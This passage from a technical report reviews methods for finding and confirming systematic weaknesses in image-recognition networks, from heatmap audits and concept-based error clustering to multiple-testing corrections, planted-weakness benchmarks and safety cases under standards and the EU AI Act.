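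The researchers drew five kinds of heatmap for each image. All five combine the activations of the network's last convolutional block, but with different weights. The table shows how often the brightest point lay outside the polyp, and how far the network's raw score fell, on average, when the researchers blanked out the highlighted fifth of the image.

| Heatmap | Brightest point outside the polyp | Fall in raw score |
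|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 0.67 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 0.52 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 1.66 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 1.69 |
| Fixed spot at the image centre | 47.1% | – |
| Random heatmap | 82.6% | – |
| Random fifth of the pixels deleted | – | 1.91 |

The network and its answers were the same in every row. An auditor who used only Grad-CAM++ would conclude that the network usually relied on the wrong part of the picture, while one who used only HiResCAM would conclude that it usually relied on the right part. Three of the five methods located the polyp no better than a fixed spot in the middle of the picture.

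Eigen-CAM had the best match, but it highlights the dominant pattern of activation whatever answer the network gives, so highlighting a polyp doesn't show that the polyp led to the answer "polyp". The deletion test doesn't show this either, because deleting random pixels lowered the score more than deleting the highlighted ones. Blanking out pixels anywhere can lower the score, because it makes the image unlike those the network trained on.

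The best method also depended on the network. Across nine networks (three designs, each trained three times), Grad-CAM's brightest point missed the polyp in 10.5% to 93.0% of the same 172 images, depending on the network. For HiResCAM, the range was 2.3% to 65.7%. The audit did not include layer-wise relevance propagation, the method HUDD uses to make its heatmaps, so engineers would need to run a similar check before treating those heatmaps as explanations.

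Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco found the network's clearest weakness by counting errors, not by looking at heatmaps. Of the 155 polyps in the ordinary test set, 149 had been lifted and dyed for removal. The network found 98% of those 149 polyps but only two of the other six. All 18 of its false alarms were on dyed tissue left after a removal. Six polyps are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the four misses and the false alarms together suggest that the network responds partly to the dye.

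### Networks that answer through named concepts

Konforti and colleagues study concept bottleneck models. In these networks, an encoder estimates how likely each concept on a list is to be present in the image, such as "blue-white veil" in a picture of a mole. A predictor then computes the answer from those estimates alone.

Their method, CB-SLICE, overwrites some of these estimates to group and explain errors on validation images:

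1. It selects the concepts that most affect the answer. For each misclassified image, it sets each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change.
2. It clusters the misclassified images by the network's estimates for the selected concepts. Extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose members share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
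3. It names each cluster by overwriting the concepts again, this time measuring how much each change affects an image's membership of its cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords.

The score for selecting concepts is

$$T = (1-c)\,D_{\text{absent}} + c\,D_{\text{present}},$$

where $c$ is the network's estimate that the concept is present. Each $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original answer probabilities, which is zero if nothing changes.

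Suppose the network gives a mole a 50% chance of being a melanoma. Setting "blue-white veil" to absent lowers this to 20%, and setting it to present raises it to 80%. Both divergences are 0.19, so $T$ is 0.19. If overwriting "hair" moves the chance only to 48% or 52%, its $T$ is 0.0008, so CB-SLICE would select "blue-white veil" first.

The weighting gives a score close to zero to a concept that the network gets wrong with almost 100% confidence, even if correcting it would fix the answer. If the network gives a 99% probability to a concept that is actually absent, setting the concept to "present" changes almost nothing, and the effect of correcting it to "absent" has a weight of only 0.01.

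The keywords may not name the concepts that caused the wrong answers, because the naming step overwrites concepts to find those that hold a cluster together. An engineer can test whether a misread concept caused the errors by replacing it with its true value and counting how many answers become correct.

### How well CB-SLICE recovers planted weaknesses

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other tools on four datasets, each with two known weak subgroups:

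- Waterbirds contains land birds over water and water birds over land.
- CelebA contains men with blond hair and women with heavy make-up.
- MetaShift contains cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- MNIST-Sum shows two handwritten digits that the network must add. Most pairs of ones are red, so the network does badly on those that aren't, and pairs of twos are rare.

The table gives Precision@10, the share of a found group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted subgroup. All the tools examined the same concept bottleneck models, in which the researchers had trained the encoder before the predictor.

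| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE came first on three datasets and roughly tied with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead was larger when the researchers counted every image in a group. On average, 66% to 90% of the images in its matching groups belonged to the planted subgroup, compared with 17% to 51% for Domino.

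CB-SLICE had two advantages in this test. It groups only errors, so correctly classified images cannot dilute its groups, and its list of concepts included the properties that defined the planted subgroups, such as the background behind a bird or the colour of the digits. On a real task, the list may omit the real cause of the errors. CB-SLICE can then name only other concepts whose estimates were changed by that cause.

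### Misread concepts and rare combinations

CB-SLICE can distinguish two reasons for failure that need different fixes. In one, the encoder gets a concept wrong. For example, the network misclassified some land birds as water birds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, including every medium-sized bird pictured at a lake. The background alone could not explain the errors, because the network correctly classified roughly 80% of land birds over water. The fix would be training images that improve its predictions of size.

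In the other kind of failure, the encoder gets every keyword concept right but the predictor still gives the wrong answer, usually because that combination was rare in training. In MNIST-Sum, only 10% of the pairs of ones were not red, and the predictor got their sum wrong even though the encoder recognised both digits. In CelebA, only about 1.5% of the male faces had blond hair and no "big nose" label, compared with about 22% of the female faces. More pictures of blond men would help here, rather than better recognition of hair colour, which the encoder already gets right.

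An engineer can't tell from an outside model's caption which stage of the network to repair. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's caption attributed the errors to "man", and another captioning method attributed them to "native".

A carmaker with an ordinary detector could label concepts in its training images, train a concept bottleneck model on them and examine that model instead. Konforti and colleagues note that using a separate model to analyse a dataset is increasingly common. This can reveal problems in the data that both models share, but the concepts that cause the new model's errors may differ from those that cause the detector's.

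### Labelling individual neurons

Ordinary networks have no list of concepts, but after training, researchers can try to work out what each neuron responds to. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

For each neuron, SemanticLens finds the images that activate it most strongly (about 30 are enough). It then uses relevance propagation to crop each image to the part relevant to the neuron's activation. CLIP or a similar model embeds the crops, and the average of these embeddings is the neuron's position in the embedding space. A user can type "watermark" and see the neurons closest to that word. SemanticLens can also label each neuron with the nearest concept from a list, or leave it unlabelled if an empty phrase fits just as well.

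The display shows each neuron as a dot on a map, with neurons for animals in one region and those for vehicles in another. For an audit, the user lists valid and suspect features of a class. A second chart plots each neuron's similarity to the valid features on one axis and to the suspect features on the other. Larger dots mark neurons that contribute more to the network's answers.

Dreyer and colleagues audited ResNet50v2, a widely used image classifier, and found that neurons for horns and rough fur contributed to the answer "ox". So did neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the training pictures of oxen. The researchers examined 26 more classes and found suspect or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

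They then tested the "ox" finding on generated pictures without an ox. When a picture showed only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, its "ox" score was easy to tell apart from those of real ox pictures (AUC above 0.98). When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers in more than half of the pictures. The background clearly affects the score. These figures don't give an error rate, though, because an answer in the top five out of 1,000 isn't necessarily the network's final answer.

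Missing labels are harder to interpret. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which the researchers took as a gap that more training data might fill. But a network can also represent a breed through several neurons together, none of which would match the breed's name on its own. Labels are also less useful for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which were common in VGG-16 and in vision transformers, a newer type of network. SemanticLens can instead label the features of a sparse autoencoder, which may be easier to tell apart.

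### Is the active neuron the cause?

A neuron that is active during failures may not be causing them. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses more people at night because they are harder to see, and one of its neurons responds to street lamps. The neuron will be active in most of the misses, but switching it off will not help the detector find the people it missed. To test whether a neuron contributes to the failures, an engineer has to change its activity and see whether the errors change.

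Dreyer and colleagues made such a change to a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma. Using SemanticLens, they had found neurons for red skin and blue plasters that counted towards "not melanoma", and neurons for rulers that counted slightly more towards "melanoma". None of these features should affect the diagnosis, so the researchers removed 40 such neurons from the 512 in the second-to-last layer.

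Removing those 40 neurons barely reduced the features' effect on the diagnosis. When the researchers added a red tint to pictures of harmless moles and other conditions, the altered network's accuracy still fell by more than 20%. Other neurons must also have carried information about redness, even though redness was not in their labels. A label describes only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and weaker responses spread over many neurons can influence the answer just as much.

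Retraining worked much better than removing parts of the network. The researchers used the labelled neurons to find suspect features, removed the training images that contained them, and pasted rulers, plasters and similar features at random onto the rest. The labels therefore worked well for finding problems in the data, but they were a poor guide to which parts of the network to remove.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), Hu, Gopinath and colleagues tried to trace errors to larger parts of a network. They divided an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding, and a head, the final layer, which turns the embedding into an answer. They translated each misclassified image's embedding into CLIP's space and had CLIP classify it. If CLIP got the right answer, the embedding must have contained enough information,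 so they attributed the error to the head. Otherwise they attributed it to the encoder.

The network misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP could classify 145 of these from the original picture, and the method attributed 61 of those errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged different parts of the network by randomising some of their weights.

| Damaged part | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
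|---|---|---|
| Layers throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block inside the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method located the damage correctly when it was in the head or spread through the encoder. When the damage was in a single block of the encoder, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. The damage also caused errors on most of the test images, whereas the original network failed on only 3%, so locating it doesn't show that the split of 61 to 84 is accurate. Before rebuilding the encoder, an engineer could quickly retrain the head alone and count how many of the 84 errors disappear on new images of the same kind.

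## Whether a reported weakness is real

Before engineers retrain a network or look for a faulty part, they need to know whether the reported weakness exists. Suppose a tool reports that a detector often misses pedestrians in dark clothing. This report could be wrong for several reasons, each of which needs its own test. The tool may have selected the pedestrians the detector missed and left out similar ones it found. The detector may have missed more people in that subgroup by chance. Someone may have misread what the images have in common. Or the real cause may be something that often accompanies dark clothing, such as poor light.

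### Selection

Tools that search for errors can report a weakness that isn't real, because they tend to return misclassified inputs. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, but it seems to fail on all of them because the tool returns only the errors. With 200 such pictures in the test set, the tool would return the 20 misclassified ones and leave out the 180 correct ones. If the classifier is also right on 90% of all pictures, this group is not a weakness.

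To test the report, an engineer writes down the description, collects new pictures that fit it without looking at the classifier's answers, and counts the errors. On 200 new pictures of zebras with people, this classifier would be right about 180 times. A large weakness takes fewer pictures to confirm. If a detector misses 20 of 100 new pedestrians in dark clothing, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 13% to 29%, well above an average miss rate of 5%.

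Counting every matching picture in the old test set takes less work, and it would also reveal the 180 correct answers. But it leaves a milder bias, because the engineer chose this subgroup for its high error rate. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people in the long run, whatever they look like, and an engineer compares 162 separate subgroups of 400 people. Luck alone would give the worst subgroup a miss rate of about 8%. That exceeds 1.5 times the average, the cut-off Gannamaneni and colleagues used in most of their experiments. On new data, the subgroup's miss rate would fall back to about 5%.

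### Chance

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried their method on a synthetic table with nine two-valued properties, which produce 162 subgroups when searched singly and in pairs. A 5% significance test wrongly flags a sound subgroup one time in twenty, so it would flag about eight of the 162 even if the model had no weakness. Overlap between the subgroups doesn't change this average, but it makes false alarms tend to occur together, so one test set might produce none and another twenty.

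The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A subgroup's p-value is the chance of seeing at least that many errors if the subgroup were no worse than average. With 162 tests, a subgroup counts as weak only if its p-value is below 0.05/162, or about 0.0003. This correction keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes moderate weaknesses in rare groups hard to detect. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians and five of 40 wheelchair users. The p-value is 0.048, which is below the ordinary 5% threshold. To meet the corrected threshold, the detector would have to miss nine of the 40.

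The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/162, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then accepts every subgroup up to the last one that is below its limit. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented search:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00031 |
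| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00062 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.00093 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.00123 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00154 |

If all the later p-values are also above their limits, this method accepts three subgroups, while Bonferroni accepts only the top one. On average, at most 5% of the subgroups it accepts should be false alarms. That guarantee assumes the tests are independent or tend to succeed together. Subgroups such as "male" and "female" break this assumption, because one's error rate is above average whenever the other's is below. Zhang and colleagues applied this correction to the stricter version of GH-ESD, their method for testing written hypotheses, and its results remained stable.

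Engineers can also run fewer tests by searching one half of the data, writing down the five worst subgroups, and testing only those five on the other half. The Bonferroni limit is then 0.01 instead of 0.0003. If they had a single hypothesis, about wheelchair users, five misses among 40 new wheelchair users would be statistically significant. The two halves must be independent, though. If neighbouring frames of one video fall in both halves, the second half partly repeats the first, so testing on it confirms little.

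A model may still perform poorly on a subgroup that fails these tests. Zhang and colleagues could not decide the hypothesis "cars occluded severely by trees" because they had too few examples. A subgroup may also pass with a gap too small to matter. With 50,000 people in a subgroup, a miss rate of 5.4% against an average of 5% passes even the Bonferroni test. Engineers therefore need the size of the gap and its confidence interval as well as the p-value.

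Thousands of reported weak subgroups may also have far fewer causes. When Chen and colleagues repaired one of the weak subgroups that HiBug2 had found, the model improved on overlapping weak subgroups too. They conclude that such subgroups are not distinct bugs.

### Misreading

People can misdescribe a real weakness that a tool has found. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson and colleagues measured how often people describe such weaknesses correctly. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and examined its failures to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, tools that cluster embeddings while taking errors into account, each supplied 20 groups of pictures. The researchers made 20 more groups from randomly drawn errors as a baseline.

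Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of pictures. For each group, they saw 20 pictures, wrote a hypothesis about what kind of picture the network did poorly on, and marked the pictures that fitted it. The study produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test pictures by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched it. They wrote rules for borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", a picture had to show at least one person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. While sorting, they did not know which tool had produced the group or how well the network had done on the pictures. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching pictures than on typical pictures of the same object.

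They found enough matching pictures (at least 15) for only 136 of the 180 hypotheses. The middle column below gives the main results, and the other two columns give the results from alternative ways of checking.

| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Correct, compared with all pictures of the object | Correct, with a different search for matching pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
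| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino clearly beat random errors under all three checks, but PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could be due to chance. The result is more convincing because the researchers had helped create PlaneSpot and had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

The percentages are much less certain than the order, because they depend on how the researchers found the matching pictures. CLIP tends to rank clear views higher. The network detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked highest for "broccoli", but only 58% in the whole test set. The main check therefore compared two sets of pictures that CLIP had chosen. The search for the last column looked for pictures that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone. In a small trial, this search returned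 more pictures that really matched, but the network did worse on them.

All the pictures used to check the hypotheses also came from the test set that the tools had already searched. They could include the errors that prompted a hypothesis, so the selection bias described above may have inflated all three columns. The 44 hypotheses with too few matching pictures may well have concerned rarer properties, which are often the ones engineers know least about.

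Johnson and colleagues found no sign that hypotheses fitting most of a group's pictures were more likely to be correct than those fitting a few. On average, the students' descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 pictures in a group from either tool and 9 of 20 in a random group. Among the tools' groups, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 pictures. The correlation between the number of matching pictures and the size of the performance gap was 0.08. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3, but even then the number of matches would be a poor guide.

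In the zebra example, the twenty misclassified pictures all fit their description, but the viewer never sees the 180 that the classifier got right. A good match between pictures and description shows that the pictures share a property, but the engineer still has to test the model on other pictures with that property. One student asked for a way to retrieve more pictures from the dataset while writing the description.

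People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' groups, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. An engineer who asks one colleague to describe a group may therefore get a hypothesis that another colleague would not have suggested. The disagreement is useful if the team treats each description as a separate hypothesis and checks them all on new pictures.

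### Confounding

Even if a subgroup's error rate is also high on new data, the property in its description may not be the cause. For example, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, 2024) argues that a network's reliance on the chest drains described earlier can explain why it performs differently on men and women.

For example, suppose a network finds 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 60% in patients without one, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women have drains, the network finds 84% of the men's collapsed lungs and 75% of the women's. The nine-point gap is real, and the women are worse off, but adding X-rays of women with drains to the training data would not narrow it. The gap disappears when men and women with the same drain status are compared, or when patients are weighted so that drains are equally common in both sexes.

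*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends weighted estimates of this kind and an explicit statement of the analyst's causal assumptions. It also warns that if selection into the dataset was biased, comparisons between subgroups may be invalid unless the analyst makes assumptions about that bias.

When many properties are considered, few inputs match on all of them, so there is too little data for exact comparisons. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, match similar inputs instead. They studied a network that labels every pixel in street scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, which draws its pedestrians from a numbered set of 3D figures. They scored each pedestrian by the intersection over union of the predicted and true outlines, and the network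 did worst on figures 9 and 23.

To find out whether a figure was itself the problem, they compared it with a figure on which the network did well:

1. They took the figure with fewer pedestrians in the data. For each of its pedestrians, they looked for the most similar one drawn with the other figure. Similarity depended on distance from the car, the share of the body in view, the number of pixels, the size of the box around the person and the horizontal position, with each property rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
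2. They discarded pairs that were more than 0.2 apart.
3. They averaged the difference in score over the remaining pairs.

The method is called counterfactual because the matched pedestrian stands in for a case that did not happen, in which a different figure appeared in the same scene. The table shows how far figures 9 and 23 fell behind each of the four best figures, before and after matching.

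| Compared with | Figure 9, all pedestrians | Figure 9, matched pairs | Figure 23, all pedestrians | Figure 23, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Figure 9's gap almost vanished after matching, so its low average came mostly from the situations in which it appeared. Figure 4 also scored poorly in those situations, averaging 0.41 for its pedestrians that resembled figure 9's and 0.60 for the rest. Generating more training images of figure 9 would therefore probably have been a waste of effort. Figure 23's gap grew after matching, which suggests that the network has trouble with the figure itself. Figure 23 had half as many training examples as figure 26, which scored best. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation,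 because figure 8 had far fewer examples than figure 9 and still scored much higher.

Matching can only control for recorded properties, and the five used here did not include posture or lighting. Matching on any one of them narrowed the spread of differences between paired pedestrians by at most 13%, and each further property narrowed it by less. The researchers also left out pedestrians that the network missed completely, so the result covers how accurately it outlined people, not how often it missed them.

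Engineers also have to decide which properties to match on. Gannamaneni and colleagues give the example of a classifier that does poorly on one breed of dog. If many photographs of that breed came from a different camera, matching on the camera removes an effect of how the data were collected. But matching on size, if the breed is small, removes part of what distinguishes the breed. A detector may miss children because they are short. Comparing them only with adults who look equally small could make the performance gap disappear, although the children would be in just as much danger.

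A more direct test would be to render the same scenes again with only the figure changed. The researchers considered this too resource-intensive for a large analysis, but an engineer checking one or two suspect properties could probably do it.

### SpotCheck

The tests described so far check the weaknesses a tool reported, but they cannot show how many it missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real network's weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures and plants every weakness deliberately. The pictures contain squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in colour, size and texture, and a network learns to detect whether a square is present. To plant a weakness, SpotCheck mislabels all the training pictures of one kind, such as those with an orange striped square and some text on a speckled background.

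The researchers made 100 set-ups, each with one to three planted weaknesses. The networks were right on about 99% of pictures outside the planted subgroups and on almost none inside them, so any other weaknesses had to be small.

A reported group belongs to a planted weakness if at least 80% of the group's pictures come from it. A tool has found the weakness if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. The two main scores are

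$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{planted weaknesses found}}{\text{all planted weaknesses}}, \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{reported groups that belong to no planted weakness}}{\text{all reported groups}}.$$

Suppose a network has two planted weaknesses, A and B, with 100 pictures each, and a tool reports three groups that don't overlap. The first group has 60 pictures, 54 of them from A. The second has 40, 34 of them from A. Both groups belong to A and together contain 88% of it, so the tool has found A. The third group has 100 pictures, but only 50 come from B, so it belongs to neither weakness. The discovery rate is 1/2 because the tool found one of the two weaknesses, and the false discovery rate is 1/3 because one of the three groups belongs to neither.

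The researchers then repeated the experiment with COCO photographs. They planted weaknesses such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks that recognise animals, vehicles or furniture, and lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. Barlow, another of the tools, sorts images with a decision tree.

| Tool | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
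|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

On photographs, even the best tool missed about half of the planted weaknesses, despite the easier thresholds. The low false discovery rates are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers calculated them only for set-ups in which a tool found at least one weakness, and only for as many of its top groups as it needed to reach its discovery rate. They could not calculate a rate for photographs, because a group that matches no planted weakness might be a natural weakness. Konforti and colleagues found such a weakness in their digit-adding test, where the network often misread a 3 on the right as a 2. Nobody had planted it, so a benchmark would count it as a false discovery.

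Several things made planted weaknesses harder to find:

- All the tools did worse when a network had more weaknesses. Earlier benchmarks had mostly planted only one.
- Most tools did worse on narrowly defined weaknesses, which contain fewer pictures. On the drawn shapes, Spotlight was the exception.
- Every tool struggled when a weakness depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.
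- Settings mattered a great deal. On 20 separate set-ups, Spotlight found 88% of the weaknesses when its minimum region size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half at 0.5% or 4%. Engineers with a real network have no planted weaknesses to guide this choice.

Tools also often merged several weaknesses into one group. When PlaneSpot missed a weakness in the drawn shapes, on average 57% of that weakness's pictures were in merged groups. The researchers inspected the ten set-ups where this was worst. In eight of them, the weaknesses were clearly separate on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the clustering must have merged them. A person trying to name such a group would be looking for a single property that the weaknesses might not share.

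Real weaknesses are probably harder to find than SpotCheck's. Few real networks fail on every member of a subgroup, and few datasets mislabel a whole subgroup. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of planting weaknesses in 50 further set-ups. Mislabelling half of a subgroup's pictures produced all the intended weaknesses in 36 set-ups, and mislabelling 30% did so in only five. Leaving the subgroup out of the training data never worked, because the networks could still handle the unfamiliar combinations of shapes.

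### Newer comparisons

Later tests have not settled which tool is best. The table ranks PlaneSpot, Domino and Spotlight in each comparison that included at least two of them.

| Comparison | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Plumb and colleagues, drawn shapes | PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino |
| Plumb and colleagues, photographs | PlaneSpot, Domino, Spotlight |
| Johnson and colleagues, correct hypotheses | Domino, PlaneSpot |
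| Yu and colleagues, 886 settings | Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot |
| Konforti and colleagues, four datasets | Domino, Spotlight |

PlaneSpot ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the test, partly because the tests measure different things. SpotCheck requires a tool to recover most of a weakness, whereas Precision@10, which Yu and Konforti and their colleagues used, is based on only ten pictures from a group. A tool that returns ten correct examples from a small part of a weakness can get a perfect score on Precision@10 and still not count as having found the weakness in SpotCheck. Domino did better than Spotlight on everything except the drawn shapes. Plumb and colleagues attribute this exception partly to Domino's use of CLIP, which probably suits photographs better than synthetic shapes.

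The GESD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues uses failures that real detectors made rather than artificially planted ones. GH-ESD's hypotheses covered 90% of the defined failures, and HiBug2's subgroups covered 71%. However, 26% of GH-ESD's reports and 64% of HiBug2's matched no defined failure. A language model judged the matches, but these rates suggest that false reports are much more common on real images than on drawn shapes.

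The same tool can get very different results on the same dataset and metric. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues list a perfect Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the network. The choice of validation images probably explains part of the difference. In the training data, most land birds appear over land and most water birds over water, but the official validation images do not follow this pattern, so they contain many of the birds on which networks fail. Konforti and colleagues considered this an unfair hint and drew their validation images from the training set, where such birds are rare. Engineers often draw their training and test images from the same source too, so they should expect results closer to the lower figures.

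## What safety standards and regulators ask to be shown

Once engineers have confirmed a weakness on new images, someone still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Safety engineers present the argument that it is in a safety case. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety case as a justification of a system's safety "for a given application in a defined operating environment".

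### From a top claim down to evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the network is sufficiently safe", and breaks it into narrower sub-claims until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. It also states the context and assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge one step instead of the whole argument.

Here is a sketch for the pedestrian detector of an invented shuttle bus, with invented limits.

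| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector is safe enough to trigger emergency braking on the shuttle's route |
| Context | The ODD: city streets, daylight and dusk, speeds up to 30 km/h, every kind of pedestrian found there |
| Sub-claim 1 | The detector misses at most 6% of the pedestrians on the route |
| Evidence for 1 | The miss rate, adjusted to the mix of pedestrians on the route |
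| Sub-claim 2 | It misses at most 8% of any subgroup that the ODD describes |
| Evidence for 2 | A search over combinations of attributes, then tests of the worst subgroups on new images |
| Sub-claim 3 | The test data contain enough pedestrians of each kind |
| Evidence for 3 | Counts for each combination of attributes |
| Assumptions | The attribute labels are accurate, the list of attributes is complete, and the mix of pedestrians stays the same |

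Subgroup analysis supplies the evidence for sub-claim 2. The invented detector from earlier sections would not satisfy this sub-claim, because it misses 10% of partly occluded pedestrians and 50% of wheelchair users. The team could retrain the detector, slow the shuttle down, or add a radar and argue that the radar makes up for the camera's misses. Removing wheelchair users from the ODD would not help, since the shuttle would still meet them.

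The analysis also affects sub-claim 1. Zhao and colleagues measure reliability as the probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act:

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x O_p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the network is wrong on } x]$$

$O_p(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ in use, and the second factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If we divide the inputs into subgroups that don't overlap, the pfd is the sum of each subgroup's error rate multiplied by the probability that the vehicle meets it.

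Wheelchair users make up 0.4% of the invented test set, where the overall miss rate is 5%. On a route past a clinic, where they make up 5% of pedestrians, it becomes

$$0.05 \times 50\% + 0.95 \times 4.8\% = 7.1\%.$$

The detector meets the 6% limit on the test set but exceeds it on the route. The team can calculate this only if it has measured the miss rate for wheelchair users separately.

A real limit would come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. A second sensor can justify a looser limit for the camera, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a difficult input may cause both sensors to fail. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked van can be hard for both a camera and a radar to detect.

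One proposal is to build confidence in two steps. Evidence from development, such as tests and formal proofs, gives some initial confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below a limit. A statistical method then raises or lowers that confidence using records of operation, assuming the worst case consistent with the initial evidence. The published theorems assume that the mix of inputs stays constant, so a change such as a new clinic on the route would weaken the argument.

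### Law, standards and guidance

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards, which carmakers can use to show that they followed accepted practice. Regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also publish guidance on the evidence they expect.

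| Document | Force | Status in December 2026 | Subgroup analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Names accuracy for groups of people, leaves the method open |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Published in 2022 | Implied |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Published in December 2024 | Implied |
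| EASA's AI concept paper | Guidance | Issue 2 published in March 2024, Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | Implied, method open |
| Good machine learning practice principles (FDA with the Canadian and British regulators) | Guidance | Published in October 2021 | Named, method open |

None of these documents requires a particular search tool such as Domino or SliceLine.

### The delay to the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest product duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start date of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because the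 technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the duties were late.

Systems already on the market at the start date are exempt from the duties unless their makers change the design significantly. A polyp detector that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. However, if its maker intends it for use by public authorities, it must comply by August 2030.

The same regulation clarified that "safety component" does not cover AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. A component whose failure endangers people or property still counts, so pedestrian detection in a braking system fits. But most of the Act's duties still don't apply directly to cars, because cars fall under Section B of its list of product laws, *Annex I*. As artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the annex, Section B also covers railways and unmanned aircraft, while medical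 devices are in Section A.

Section A products must meet all the high-risk duties, although by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and the duties can be reduced. Only a few articles apply to Section B products, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. Those changes oblige the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars, trains or aircraft. The requirements will therefore bind carmakers only in the form that future vehicle rules give them.

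### What the AI Act requires

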